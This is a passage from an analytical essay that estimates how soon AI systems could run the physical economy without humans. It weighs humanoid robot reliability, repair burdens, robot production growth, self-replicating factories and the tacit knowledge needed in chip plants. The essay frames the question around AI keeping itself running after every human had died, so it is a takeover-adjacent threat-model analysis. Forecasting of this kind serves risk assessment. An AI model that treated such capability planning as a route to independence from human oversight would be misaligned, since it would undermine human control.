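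Figure's totals imply an average of one cycle every 150 seconds, nearly twice the target, though the robots may have spent part of that time waiting for the production line. Even if 99% of loads succeeded, a ten-hour shift would include about four bad ones, so the robot could only meet the goal of no interventions by correcting its own mistakes. Figure says hardware rarely failed, but the forearm failed most often, so it simplified the wrist electronics in the next model. BMW also had to install barriers and partitions and improve the plant's 5G coverage, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. BMW was evidently satisfied enough to continue, as TimesLIVE's *BMW expands use of humanoid robots at US production plants* reported in June 2026 that the new model, Figure 03, would start sorting parts for the assembly line there.

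Other companies report better numbers over shorter periods. Xiaomi's humanoids load nuts in its car factory, and their success rate rose from 90.2% in March 2026 to 98% in July, one point below the human standard. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026), a Polish report, calculates that a robot taking 76 seconds per operation would fail almost eight times in an eight-hour shift, compared with fewer than four times for a person. Xiaomi has not said how often people had to step in or the robots needed servicing. In a Chinese tablet factory, four AgiBot robots checked products for a full shift with over 99.9% success and at nearly human speed, according to 24 Chasa's *Хуманоидни роботи вече работят в китайски завод за електроника*, a Bulgarian report. Each operation took 18 to 20 seconds, so each robot would fail at an operation about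 once every five hours. That is much better than at ZhaoFeng, but one shift is too short to show whether motors and joints will last.

The longest unbroken run was a live stream in May 2026. *BMW Figure 03*, a German blog post, says that three Figure 03 robots sorted about 250,000 parcels over eight days without a hardware failure. Even if all three worked around the clock, they did only 576 hours of work between them. If breakdowns come at random, robots that broke down every 190 hours on average would have a one-in-twenty chance of finishing the stream without a breakdown. So the stream is decent evidence that Figure 03 can usually sort parcels for more than a week before breaking down, but it can't show that the robot would last a year.

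Low speed and short battery life look easier to fix than breakdowns. UBTech, another Chinese maker, said its Walker S2 was only 30 to 50% as productive as a human worker, and it aims for 80% by 2027, according to Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. Global Times' *Largest embodied AI robot cluster enters mass parcel-feeding duty at postal hub* reports Robotera's claim that its 45 robots at a postal centre in Hangzhou increased their throughput by 25% in under three months. Figure 03's battery lasts only about five hours, but UBTech's demonstration robots can swap their own batteries, and Robotera's can run on mains power. Battery life would matter more for robots sent to repair a power line far from any socket.

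### Robots that repair robots

At BMW and ZhaoFeng, people could repair the robots. Self-sufficient AI would need robots to repair one another and to make the spare parts. Suppose a robot works for *T* hours on average before it breaks down, and each repair takes *R* hours of robot labour. *R* includes finding the fault, fitting the new part and all the work of making that part, starting at the mine. The share of the robots' time left for everything else is

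1 − *R*/*T*

*R* therefore has to be well below *T*. If the two are equal, the robots spend all their time repairing each other, and if *R* is larger, they break down faster than they can repair each other. Even when *R* is smaller, they need enough time left to run the mines, power stations and chip factories, and to replace robots that are beyond repair.

| Robot labour per repair, parts included | Breakdown every week (168 hours) | Breakdown every 1,000 hours | Breakdown every 10,000 hours |
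|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 5% of the fleet's time | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 50 hours | 30% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 140 hours | 83% | 14% | 1.4% |
| 500 hours | Impossible | 50% | 5% |

In the debate with Cotra, Lee imagines a robot that works for a week and then has to go back to the factory because a motor in its elbow has worn out. Suppose a person could replace the motor in three hours. A robot as slow as ZhaoFeng's, which takes about 2.7 times as long as a person, would need eight hours. If each robot worked non-stop between breakdowns, these repairs would take up only 5% of the fleet's time.

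Making the motor could take much more labour than fitting it. The price of a part gives a rough upper limit on the labour needed to make it. If the motor costs $500 and the average wage along its supply chain is $10 an hour, making it takes at most 50 hours of human labour, or about 133 hours of work for slow robots. Adding the eight hours for fitting brings *R* to about 141, so the fleet would spend up to 84% of its time just making and fitting elbow motors. If the motor lasted ten weeks, the figure would be about 8%. These prices are illustrative, and specialised machines would do much of the work faster than a humanoid. Still, Lee's robot could come close to failing the test even if every repair went smoothly.

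By the same reasoning, a robot's price matters even to AI systems that pay no wages. At $10 an hour, a $50,000 humanoid takes at most 5,000 hours of human labour to produce. Robots as slow as ZhaoFeng's would need about 13,000 hours to do the same work. If building a robot took that much labour, each one would have to work non-stop for a year and a half to replace itself.

Some components may already last nearly that long. China Daily's *WEDZ enterprise leads in humanoid robot technology* (2025) describes a reducer, the gear unit in a robot's joint, with a rated life of more than 10,000 hours, or about fourteen months of continuous work. A humanoid needs more than twenty reducers, so if each lasted 10,000 hours, the robot would need a new one every 500 hours of work on average. The robot maker Reflex wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends, according to the Hindustan Times, which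 would take more than six years at one bend every ten seconds. But ratings and design goals for single parts don't show how long a whole robot will last, since the failure of any one of hundreds of parts can stop it.

Lee himself objected that the week-long robot wouldn't be economically viable. Self-sufficiency requires less economic efficiency, because a fleet of robots could spend half its time on repairs and still keep AI running after every human had died. But the fleet has to exist by then, and companies are unlikely to build millions of robots that need constant repair while human workers are cheaper.

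### Why the last errors take so long to remove

Factories want a success rate between 99.9% and 99.99%, according to the robot maker Galbot in Shanghai Municipal Government's *Chinese startup Galbot accelerates humanoid robotics application* (2025). A robot that succeeds 98% of the time would have to make 20 to 200 times fewer mistakes to reach that range. Going from 99% to 99.9% can take as long as going from 90% to 99%, because both remove nine tenths of the remaining errors.

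Engineers fix the most common causes of error first, which leaves a long list of rare ones, such as a badly shaped part or a reflection in a patch of oil. A fault that spoils one part in fifty shows up every half hour, but a fault that spoils one in 100,000 might well not have appeared in ZhaoFeng's whole year, so nobody could have studied it.

A lower error rate also takes longer to confirm. A robot that fails each attempt with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of completing *n* attempts without a failure. This chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, so that many attempts without a failure is good evidence that the true failure rate is below *p*.

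| Success rate | Average time between failures, at 40 seconds a part | Unbroken run needed to confirm it | Time for fifteen robots to complete the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 33 minutes | 150 parts | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 67 minutes | 300 parts | 13 minutes |
| 99.9% | 11 hours | 3,000 parts | 2.2 hours |
| 99.99% | 4.6 days | 30,000 parts | 22 hours |
| 99.999% | 46 days | 300,000 parts | 9 days |

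If the number of robots stays the same, each tenfold cut in errors requires about ten times as much work to find and check the remaining faults. If the number of robots also grows tenfold at each stage, each cut can take about as long as the last. Steady progress therefore depends on a growing fleet, but a company can't easily sell more robots while they are still unreliable.

### Starship and Waymo

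Lee has watched two companies go through this process. One is Starship Technologies, whose delivery robots he saw six years before the debate. It began its campus service at George Mason University in 2019 with 25 robots. The company says that by June 2026 it had more than 3,000 robots at over 300 locations in eight countries and had made more than 10 million deliveries.

The same month, Starship announced that it would stop serving American universities. CampusIDNews' *Starship robots exit higher ed* reports that it left 60 campuses and moved 1,200 robots, 40% of its fleet, to grocery deliveries. Students liked the robots, but the company expected to earn more from groceries, and new robots are expensive and take time to build. Starship says it now makes about a fifth of grocery deliveries in Finland, at $3 to $4 less than an ordinary courier. So after twelve years the business seems to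 have found work that pays, but it still has too few robots to meet demand.

Starship's plans are a test of Lee's pessimism. Starship had about 2,700 robots and wanted 12,000 by 2027, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Lieferroboter trotzen Schnee, Eis und dem Fachkräftemangel*, a German article from January 2026. Five months later the company reported just over 3,000. It would have to build much faster to reach its target.

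Waymo's cars better illustrate how long it takes to get from 99% to 99.99% reliability. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks recalls first riding in one of their predecessors in 2012. By August 2026, Waymo had a licence to run about 4,000 cars in San Francisco. It served five major American cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. But in May it took its cars off freeways after several safety incidents.

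Brooks also describes the people who still help the cars. Customer agents answer calls from passengers, remote staff tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers come to shut doors that passengers have left open. Delivery robots need people to load and unload them, and to take over by remote control when something goes wrong. Some of this work, such as shutting doors, exists only because the cars carry passengers, but traffic lights would still lose power in a world without humans. Counting driverless vehicles therefore overstates how independent transport is of people.

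### Brooks's time scales

Brooks describes long delays, and thinks forecasters often go wrong by confusing how long research takes with how long hype, deployment or economic change takes.

| Step | Usual time, according to Brooks | His example |
|---|---|---|
| From a research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Artificial neurons, from 1943 to their breakthrough in labelling images in 2012 |
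| From obscurity to constant publicity | Can be about a year | AI agents, from mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
| From a well-engineered product to wide use | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux, from 1991 to Microsoft's adoption of it in 2012 |
| From wide use to a reshaped economy | More than 50 years | Electric power in homes, shipping containers |

Driverless cars fit this pattern. Brooks heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987, and almost forty years later Waymo's fleet is still a tiny fraction of the cars on American roads.

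Brooks predicts that dexterous hands for humanoid robots will be generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hopes, by 2040. If robots with such hands then took more than twenty years to come into wide use, they would do so after 2050, later than Lee's earliest plausible date for self-sufficient AI. This probably overstates the delay, because part of the twenty years comes from businesses that wait to see how a product works for others or don't want to change. AI could become self-sufficient without first reshaping every industry outside the AI production stack, and some of the largest companies in that stack are already eager to expand.

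### Reasons to expect faster progress

Better general models might make robots highly reliable sooner. A robot that understands what it is doing may cope with new situations, so engineers would not have to collect examples of every rare problem. In September 2026, Figure reported that its robots completed 56% of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour, according to Market Business News. Levi reports that the success rate of Xiaomi's robots in unusual situations rose from almost 37% to just over 63%. These are large gains, but they start from a low level. Better understanding can't stop motors from wearing out, and nobody has yet shown that it removes the last 1% of errors as easily.

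Xiaomi's progress with nuts was much faster than the history of driverless cars would suggest. Its failure rate fell from 9.8% to 2% in four months. If the rate kept falling almost fivefold every four months, Xiaomi would reach 99.99% success about thirteen months later. That is probably too optimistic, because the first errors are usually the easiest to remove. The March figure also came from only three hours of work, or about 140 operations at 76 seconds each. Levi says Agility's Digit robot had reached 98% after a year and a half of moving containers in a GXO logistics centre, though his mistake about BMW is a reason for some caution about that number.

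Prices have fallen faster than reliability has risen. According to the Hindustan Times, a robot comparable to today's $50,000 humanoids cost a New York laboratory about $1 million in the mid-2000s. The average price of humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, from 593,400 yuan to 166,400 yuan, or about $23,000. Some of that drop may be because Unitree sold more small models, which wouldn't help with heavy work. But if a capable robot cost $23,000, the upper limit on the robot labour needed to build one would fall from about 13,000 hours to about 6,000, so a robot that could work continuously for nine months could replace itself. A low price doesn't help a factory much if the robot needs a technician every half hour, but it makes frequent breakdowns easier to tolerate when another robot can take over.

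Driving also has much stricter safety demands than most factory work. A car can kill someone in a second, and fatal crashes are so rare per mile that a company needs to drive an enormous number of miles to show that its cars cause fewer of them than people do. A factory robot can work behind a fence, stop when it is unsure and try again. Brooks's own company, Robust AI, says its mobile robots work in warehouses and factories across North America without any remote operators. Their job is simpler than a humanoid's, but they show that robots don't always need the support that Waymo's cars have.

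Mistakes in repairing the AI production stack would probably do more harm than mistakes in loading bearings. A robot that drops a bearing can pick it up again, but one that damages a lithography machine or disconnects the wrong cable in a power station could stop production for weeks. An AI-run industry could still use clumsy robots in many places, provided it kept them away from the machines whose loss would do the most harm.

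## Estimating how fast robots could be built

Robots that could keep a power station running for years would do little for AI until there were millions of them. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a 2026 study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimated how soon factories could build that many. They put world production of humanoid robots in 2025 at about 16,000 and found that yearly output had been doubling every six months.

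They don't expect that pace to last. If it did, the world would have about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers wanted humanoids for research or publicity. The two researchers think four-legged robots are a better guide, because companies already use them for inspection and security. Factories made about 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025, and output was doubling every ten months. Output of robotic arms, a much older product, took about eight years to double.

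### A sudden jump in demand

Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become able to do most manual jobs, so that demand is almost unlimited and money is no obstacle. To judge how much faster production could grow, they look at cases where war forced industry to make far more of a product.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
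| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About none | 4.65-fold |
| Small camera-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About none | 1.7-fold |

In the cases judged most comparable, production grew by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 a year. Robot production might grow more slowly, since wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks. It might also grow faster, because a machine that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than anything in the table.

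In the study's main scenario, the jump in demand comes at the end of 2027. By then factories are making 200,000 humanoids a year, and the doubling time has lengthened to about nine months, so output is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives annual growth of 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold. Three years of such growth would bring output to roughly 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

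Those figures come from history alone, and the factories would still need to be built. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. With unlimited money, Denain and Rivière expect a robot factory to take six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an existing car plant can take six to ten months. The difference between China and the West matters because an American AI company might not be able to rely on Chinese robots. According to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026), recent American rules generally prevent new foreign models of advanced robots from getting the approval they need for import or sale.

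Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory floor, or roughly twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people would have to build the factories, and another 40,000 to 120,000 would have to run them. Denain and Rivière base the floor space on Agility's robot factory, which makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year and aims for 10,000. They assume it will reach 60% of that target, which is at least twelve times its current output. The resulting output per square foot is still close to that of car plants, which make about one vehicle a year for every ten square feet.

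### The shortage of reducers

Most parts of a humanoid are plentiful. Factories already make 7 billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The parts in shortest supply are the precision reducers in the joints, which turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow movement strong enough to lift a limb.

Factories worldwide make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, which suit weight-bearing joints such as those in the thighs, and about 2 million cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The fairly simple humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list needs six planetary and four cycloidal reducers. At that rate, the supply of either kind would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all the reducers went to humanoids. That is about thirty times the number of humanoids made in 2025, or five doublings.

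Suppliers can raise this limit. Reducers have to be accurate to micrometres, rather than the nanometres chips require, and they can be made outside a clean room. Denain and Rivière think existing plans should at least double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. If demand jumps, they find a ten- to thirtyfold increase plausible.

Better hands would use up much of the gain. Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 actuators (motors with their gears) in each hand, and if most makers copied it, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. Lee's doubts about robot hands are therefore relevant to how many robots can be built, as well as to how skilled they are. If AI needs robots with hands like ours, the same reducer factories might supply only a third as many robots.

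With both constraints included, Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They find 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on schedule. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck, and probably robots with simple hands. These figures are lower than the estimates based on history because building factories would take up much of 2028.

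For these ranges, Denain and Rivière also assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run everything, without superintelligent planners or robots that build robots. They don't estimate how likely the jump in demand is. It seems unlikely to happen by the end of 2027, because humanoids still fail once in fifty attempts at loading parts, and a later jump would delay all the other dates.

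### Shipments in 2026

Actual production has kept growing quickly. The market-research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, 432% more than a year earlier, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* (2026). IDC's total for 2025 was just under 18,000, according to Tarre's *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (2026). These figures imply that about 4,700 robots shipped in the first half of 2025 and 13,300 in the second. Shipments then nearly doubled in the first half of 2026.

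Growth shows some signs of having slowed since then. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives a slightly lower count of over 22,000 for the first half. A Chinese report, ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), gives Counterpoint's third-quarter figure as just over 16,000. That is about 45% above the quarterly average for the first half, which corresponds to a doubling time of about eight months. One quarter is weak evidence, but it fits Denain and Rivière's assumption that growth will slow.

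Few of these robots do the kind of work AI would need. Besides the 60% or more that went to entertainment, data collection or research, Counterpoint found that 19% went to services such as guiding visitors, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. Factories and warehouses therefore received only about 4,000 robots in six months. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and reception desks, while factory and warehouse projects were still proofs of concept.

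In his debate with Cotra, Lee said that a rapid increase in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The number has increased rapidly. But he also said that if robots were replacing people, he would expect to see humanoids that employers can put directly into a growing share of jobs, and robots that entertain visitors are weak evidence of that.

Counts of humanoid robot shipments differ by a factor of about two. TechRepublic gives the lowest, from the firm Smart Analytics Global. World Journal's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%* (2026) reports a much higher count from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, and Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) gives the highest, from a Chinese industry committee.

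| Counted by | Humanoids, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 |
| Frost & Sullivan | 36,000 |
| Chinese industry committee | Over 40,000 from China alone |

One reason is that there is no agreed definition of a humanoid. IDC includes machines on wheels if they have a roughly human form, typically a torso, a head and two arms. Firms also count robots at different stages. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* counts robots that customers have installed, while others count robots shipped from the factory. A robot that its maker keeps for its own use, like Tesla's in 2025, may never be counted as a shipment.

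These reasons probably don't explain everything, because the firms disagree even about individual companies. Counterpoint credits Unitree with more than 7,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, but IDC credits it with 5,000, according to Yeniçağ's Turkish report *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026). For Galbot, Counterpoint's figure is 1,100 and IDC's is 400. Smart Analytics Global also says that over 70% of humanoids went to industrial and commercial users, which seems to contradict Counterpoint, unless "commercial" includes robots that perform for paying customers.

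A long-range forecast depends much more on the growth rate than on this disagreement over the starting number. A twofold difference in the starting number is one doubling, so it shifts the date when the world reaches any given number of robots by only six to twelve months. IDC now expects more than 750,000 humanoids to ship in 2030, about 50% more than its previous forecast, according to ITHome's *IDC：今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近 2.5 万台同比增长 432.1%，中国独占 1.9 万台* (2026). To reach that from the roughly 50,000 that Counterpoint projects for 2026, shipments would have to double about once a year.

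Market forecasts of this kind have recently been too low. Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's 2026 humanoid shipments from 14,000 to 28,000 and then to 50,000 within about six months.

### From thousands to 100 million

Lee thinks that AI would need 100 million to a billion robots to replace human workers. Suppose factories make *P* robots a year at the start and output doubles every *d* years. After *t* years, the number they have built is

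(*P* × *d* / ln 2) × (2^(*t*/*d*) − 1)

Starting from 16,000 robots a year, production must double about thirteen times to build a stock of 100 million if it doubles every six months, and about twelve times if it doubles every year. Slower growth needs slightly fewer doublings because factories build more robots during each one.

| Doubling time | Years to 100 million | Years to a billion |
|---|---|---|
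| 6 months | 6.5 | 8 |
| 9 months | 9 | 12 |
| 1 year | 12 | 15 |
| 2 years | 22 | 29 |

The table counts years from 2025 and does not account for robots wearing out. Wear adds little delay while the fleet is growing fast, because most of the robots are new. If output doubled every year and each robot lasted two years on average, reaching 100 million robots would take only about nine months longer. Keeping that many in service would then take 50 million new robots every year.

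AI might need far fewer robots. If 30 million people work in the AI production stack today, about 7 million robots could put in the same hours by working around the clock. Doing the same work at the speed of the robots that load bearings at ZhaoFeng would take about 19 million. Ignoring time for repairs, the world could have that many after about five years of six-month doublings, or ten years of yearly ones.

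Yearly doubling from today's output would take twelve to fifteen years, which is within the ten to twenty that Lee allows between a working prototype and mass use. So he isn't unusually pessimistic about manufacturing, and he agreed with Cotra that costs fall predictably once production is growing. They disagree about when to start counting. Cotra thinks today's robot bodies may already be good enough, in which case the doublings of the past few years count, while Lee starts only when someone has a prototype with all the abilities of a human body.

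If production takes ten to twenty years, Lee's median of fifty years implies that either the prototype is thirty to forty years away or something besides robots is holding AI back.

### Robots that build robots

The largest omission from Epoch's estimate is that capable robots could help build more robots. In its research note on how fast physical industry could grow, Forethought calls the stage after AI-directed human labour "fully autonomous robot factories". Many kinds of machine in many factories would make parts for one another, so the total stock of machines would grow without any single robot copying itself. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought estimates that with today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to run it, a doubling would take about one year.

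One of Forethought's two calculations estimates how quickly factories could produce more factories. In 2022 American manufacturers added value equal to about 48% of the value of their buildings and machines. If all of that value took the form of new buildings and machines, they would double their stock in about two years. The calculation leaves out human labour, which makes up roughly half of the cost, but Forethought thinks running factories day and night would more than make up for this. Forethought then assumes that very capable AI managers would make production two to four times as fast, which reduces the estimate to a year or less.

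The other calculation estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night would do three times as much work, and Forethought doubles that figure because AI would direct the robot as well as the best workers direct themselves. The robot would do work worth $240,000 a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months.

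That would be too fast, as Forethought points out, because the price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory. An owner may spread that cost over ten years, but robots that doubled in one year would have to build all the new factory space within that year, making this part of the cost ten times as high. After allowing for this and for the expense of building in a hurry, Forethought estimates that doubling would take one to two years. It then halves that estimate, assuming AI would replace the paid human thinking that makes up half the cost of a robot.

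Forethought trusts the first calculation more, and its appendix ends with a vaguer estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades". The second calculation values a robot's work at today's wages, but the note doesn't discuss that a hundred million extra workers would soon run short of machines and materials, so each would produce less. The first calculation depends heavily on the two- to fourfold gain from AI managers, without which the answer stays at about two years.

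Neither calculation subtracts robots that wear out. If a fleet would double every year without wear, each robot contributes about 0.69 new robots a year. The fleet grows only if that is more than it loses. With an average working life of *L* years and a doubling time of *D* years before wear, the growth rate is

ln 2/*D* − 1/*L*

| Average life of a robot | What happens to a fleet that would otherwise double every year |
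|---|---|
| 1 year | Halves about every 2.3 years |
| 1.4 years | Stays about the same size |
| 2 years | Doubles every 3.6 years |
| 5 years | Doubles every 1.4 years |
| 10 years | Doubles every 1.2 years |

Each robot has to help build more than one successor before it wears out. Robots that last two years could keep AI running, but growth would be much slower than Forethought expects. Durability therefore matters far more when robots run the factories than when people do.

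### Construction, energy and mines

Slow construction has a similar effect. A fleet that would double every year if new factories could open immediately would take about 17 months to double if each factory took nine months to build, which is the slow end of Epoch's range for a hurried project in China. If each factory took two years, as it often does in the West, the fleet would take two years to double. Robot production could avoid much of this delay at first by using existing car plants, but the supply of those is limited.

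A commenter on the LessWrong version of Forethought's note argued that energy also sets a minimum doubling time if the factories run on solar power. If a solar panel takes a year to generate as much energy as it took to make, the number of panels could not double in less than about eight months, even if all their power went into making more panels. In practice, most of the power would have to go to other things. Binder's model also suggests that energy limits the speed of growth, since electricity generation takes four years to double for the first time.

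Building the first robots would require little extra mining. Ten million humanoids weighing 60 kilograms each would total 600,000 tonnes, or 2% of the weight of the wiring that the world already makes each year. But doubling all of industry would require doubling the mines too, and a new mine needs roads, power and a suitable deposit. Forethought accepts that if one kind of equipment is much harder to improve than the rest, it could slow the whole expansion.

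Forethought nevertheless expects growth to speed up after a slow start, because production gets cheaper with experience. In the industries it looked at, output usually had to double between one and ten times before costs halved, and it guesses one to five times for robots. If the figure were three, a fleet that began by doubling once a year would take three years for its first three doublings, a year and a half for the next three, and nine months for the three after that. This pattern must break at some point, because otherwise the fleet would become infinitely large after six years. The estimates also rely on costs in ordinary industries with human suppliers, and a factory can become cheaper without becoming quicker to build.

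A reasonable guess is that the first few doublings would each take two or three years, given wear, construction and power supply. That is about twice as fast as the world's stock of robots has grown recently, but slower than humanoid production is growing now with human workers. Robots that build robots would matter most later, when production runs short of human workers.

### Smaller machines

Cotra told Lee that AI might become self-sufficient without human-sized robots by using a technology closer to biology. In her scenario, superintelligent systems in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratory experiments to design small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She doesn't give an exact size, and the machines could be anything from microscopic robots down to nanobots.

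Bacteria are the main reason to take the idea of machines that copy themselves quickly seriously. Some can double in hours using materials from their surroundings, so that speed is physically possible. Small things are generally faster to build than large ones because they have more surface for their volume, which lets them absorb materials faster in proportion to their weight. A cell that weighed a trillionth of a gram and doubled every hour would grow into a tonne of cells in 60 hours if it never ran out of food.

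A bacterium can only copy itself, however, and AI would need machines that could also build computers and power supplies, or serve as them. Forethought therefore looks at animals with brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days, but fruit flies are weak and can't do much. Rats are stronger and cleverer, and their populations take about six weeks to double. Forethought concludes from these comparisons that the fastest possible doubling time for physical industry is days or weeks. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* makes a case for weekly doubling and calls this last stage "atomically precise manufacturing".

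The comparison shows that such machines could exist, but not that anyone could design them soon. Rats evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody can yet make one, or even a fruit fly, from raw materials. Designers could start from living cells instead, as Cotra's phrase "semi-biological" suggests. Cells already repair themselves and reproduce, but designers would still have to make them do industrial work that no organism has ever done.

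Lee made the related point that the human body can heal a cut finger, while nothing made of steel and plastic can repair itself that way. He thinks AI that is intelligent enough would probably find a way to build self-copying machines, but he finds it plausible that this would take a different kind of technology and decades of development.

Almost all the time on this route would go into invention rather than production, because a machine that doubled every week could go from one gram to a million tonnes in under a year. There is no trend from which to extrapolate how long invention would take, and Cotra and Lee disagree about how quickly systems far more intelligent than any human could discover radically new technology. AI could work through theory and simulations very fast, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow, and a design that fails after a month of growth takes a month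 to test. Running many experiments at once would help, except where each one depends on the result of the last. A design that needed a hundred such steps of a month each would take more than eight years, while one that needed ten would take less than a year.

Cotra thinks it is hard to argue that this route has a very low probability. That seems right, though a high probability also seems hard to defend. The route adds most to the chance of early self-sufficiency if AI far beyond human ability arrives within a few years, because forecasters then can't rule out self-sufficient AI from the number of humanoid robots alone.

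## Judging how much tacit knowledge stands in the way

Even skilled, durable and plentiful robots could lack the knowledge to run a chip factory. In his debate with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity could quite possibly need decades to get the factories running again. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Lee expects the same is true throughout the economy.

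Some of what Lee describes would survive, because the settings are probably stored in the machines or on the factory's computers. The reasons for choosing those settings would disappear, along with the knowledge of how to change them when a part wears out or a supplier alters a chemical.

Lee's thought experiment differs from Cotra's scenario in two ways that affect the answer. The people who restart Lee's factories have never worked in one, whereas Cotra expects AI systems to have been doing much of the work already. But only one industry loses its workers in Lee's version, and billions of people still run the power stations and make the spare parts. If every human died, AI systems would have to fill the gaps in all their industries at once.

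### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge. The usual example, repeated in Chicago Reference, is that people can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". For a forecast, it matters greatly whether people merely haven't written the knowledge down or can't.

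The sociologist Harry Collins therefore divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. The examples from chip factories in the table are illustrations, not his.

| Kind | Why nobody has written it down | Possible example in a chip factory |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | Someone keeps it secret, or doesn't realise that others need to be told | A pump needs an extra hour to warm up after cleaning |
| Somatic | The body can do it, but the person can't describe how | Feeling when a seal is tight enough |
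| Collective | It comes from living in a community and sharing its standards | Knowing which faults a customer will forgive |

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins claims that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but that collective knowledge can't be, "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some genius might find a way tomorrow. He adds that most activities involve all three kinds, and that they feel the same to a beginner, who needs contact with an expert in each case, even when the missing fact would fit in one sentence.

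### Building a laser from the instructions

Collins began this work by studying physicists who were trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it in early 1970. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. Several people had tried to build one from written sources alone, but nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded that way, even with unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or hired someone from such a group, and they often had to go back for more help after a failure.

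Secrecy was part of the reason. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always shows that you did the work, but never gives enough detail for anyone else to repeat it. Other physicists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

Often, though, nobody knew which details were worth mentioning. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that people who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The experts didn't fully understand the device either, and one of them had four conflicting theories of how it worked.

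The experts also passed on requirements that turned out to be unnecessary. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be very precise. A British group could not make them, and Collins estimates that it lost about six months and £2,000 as a result. Another British group filed the shapes roughly by hand, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. A newcomer who is free to experiment can therefore sometimes do without knowledge that the experts consider essential.

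Collins never claimed that it was impossible to build the laser without help. A British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version. He later concluded that much of what the laser builders had lacked was relational knowledge, which someone could have told them if they had known what to ask. *Collins*, a web page about his work, quotes his 1985 book *Changing Order* as finding that nobody succeeded with advice from a "middle man". An AI system that knew chip-making only from what engineers had written would be in much the same position as a middle man, unlike one that had operated the machines itself.

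### Reinventing the bomb

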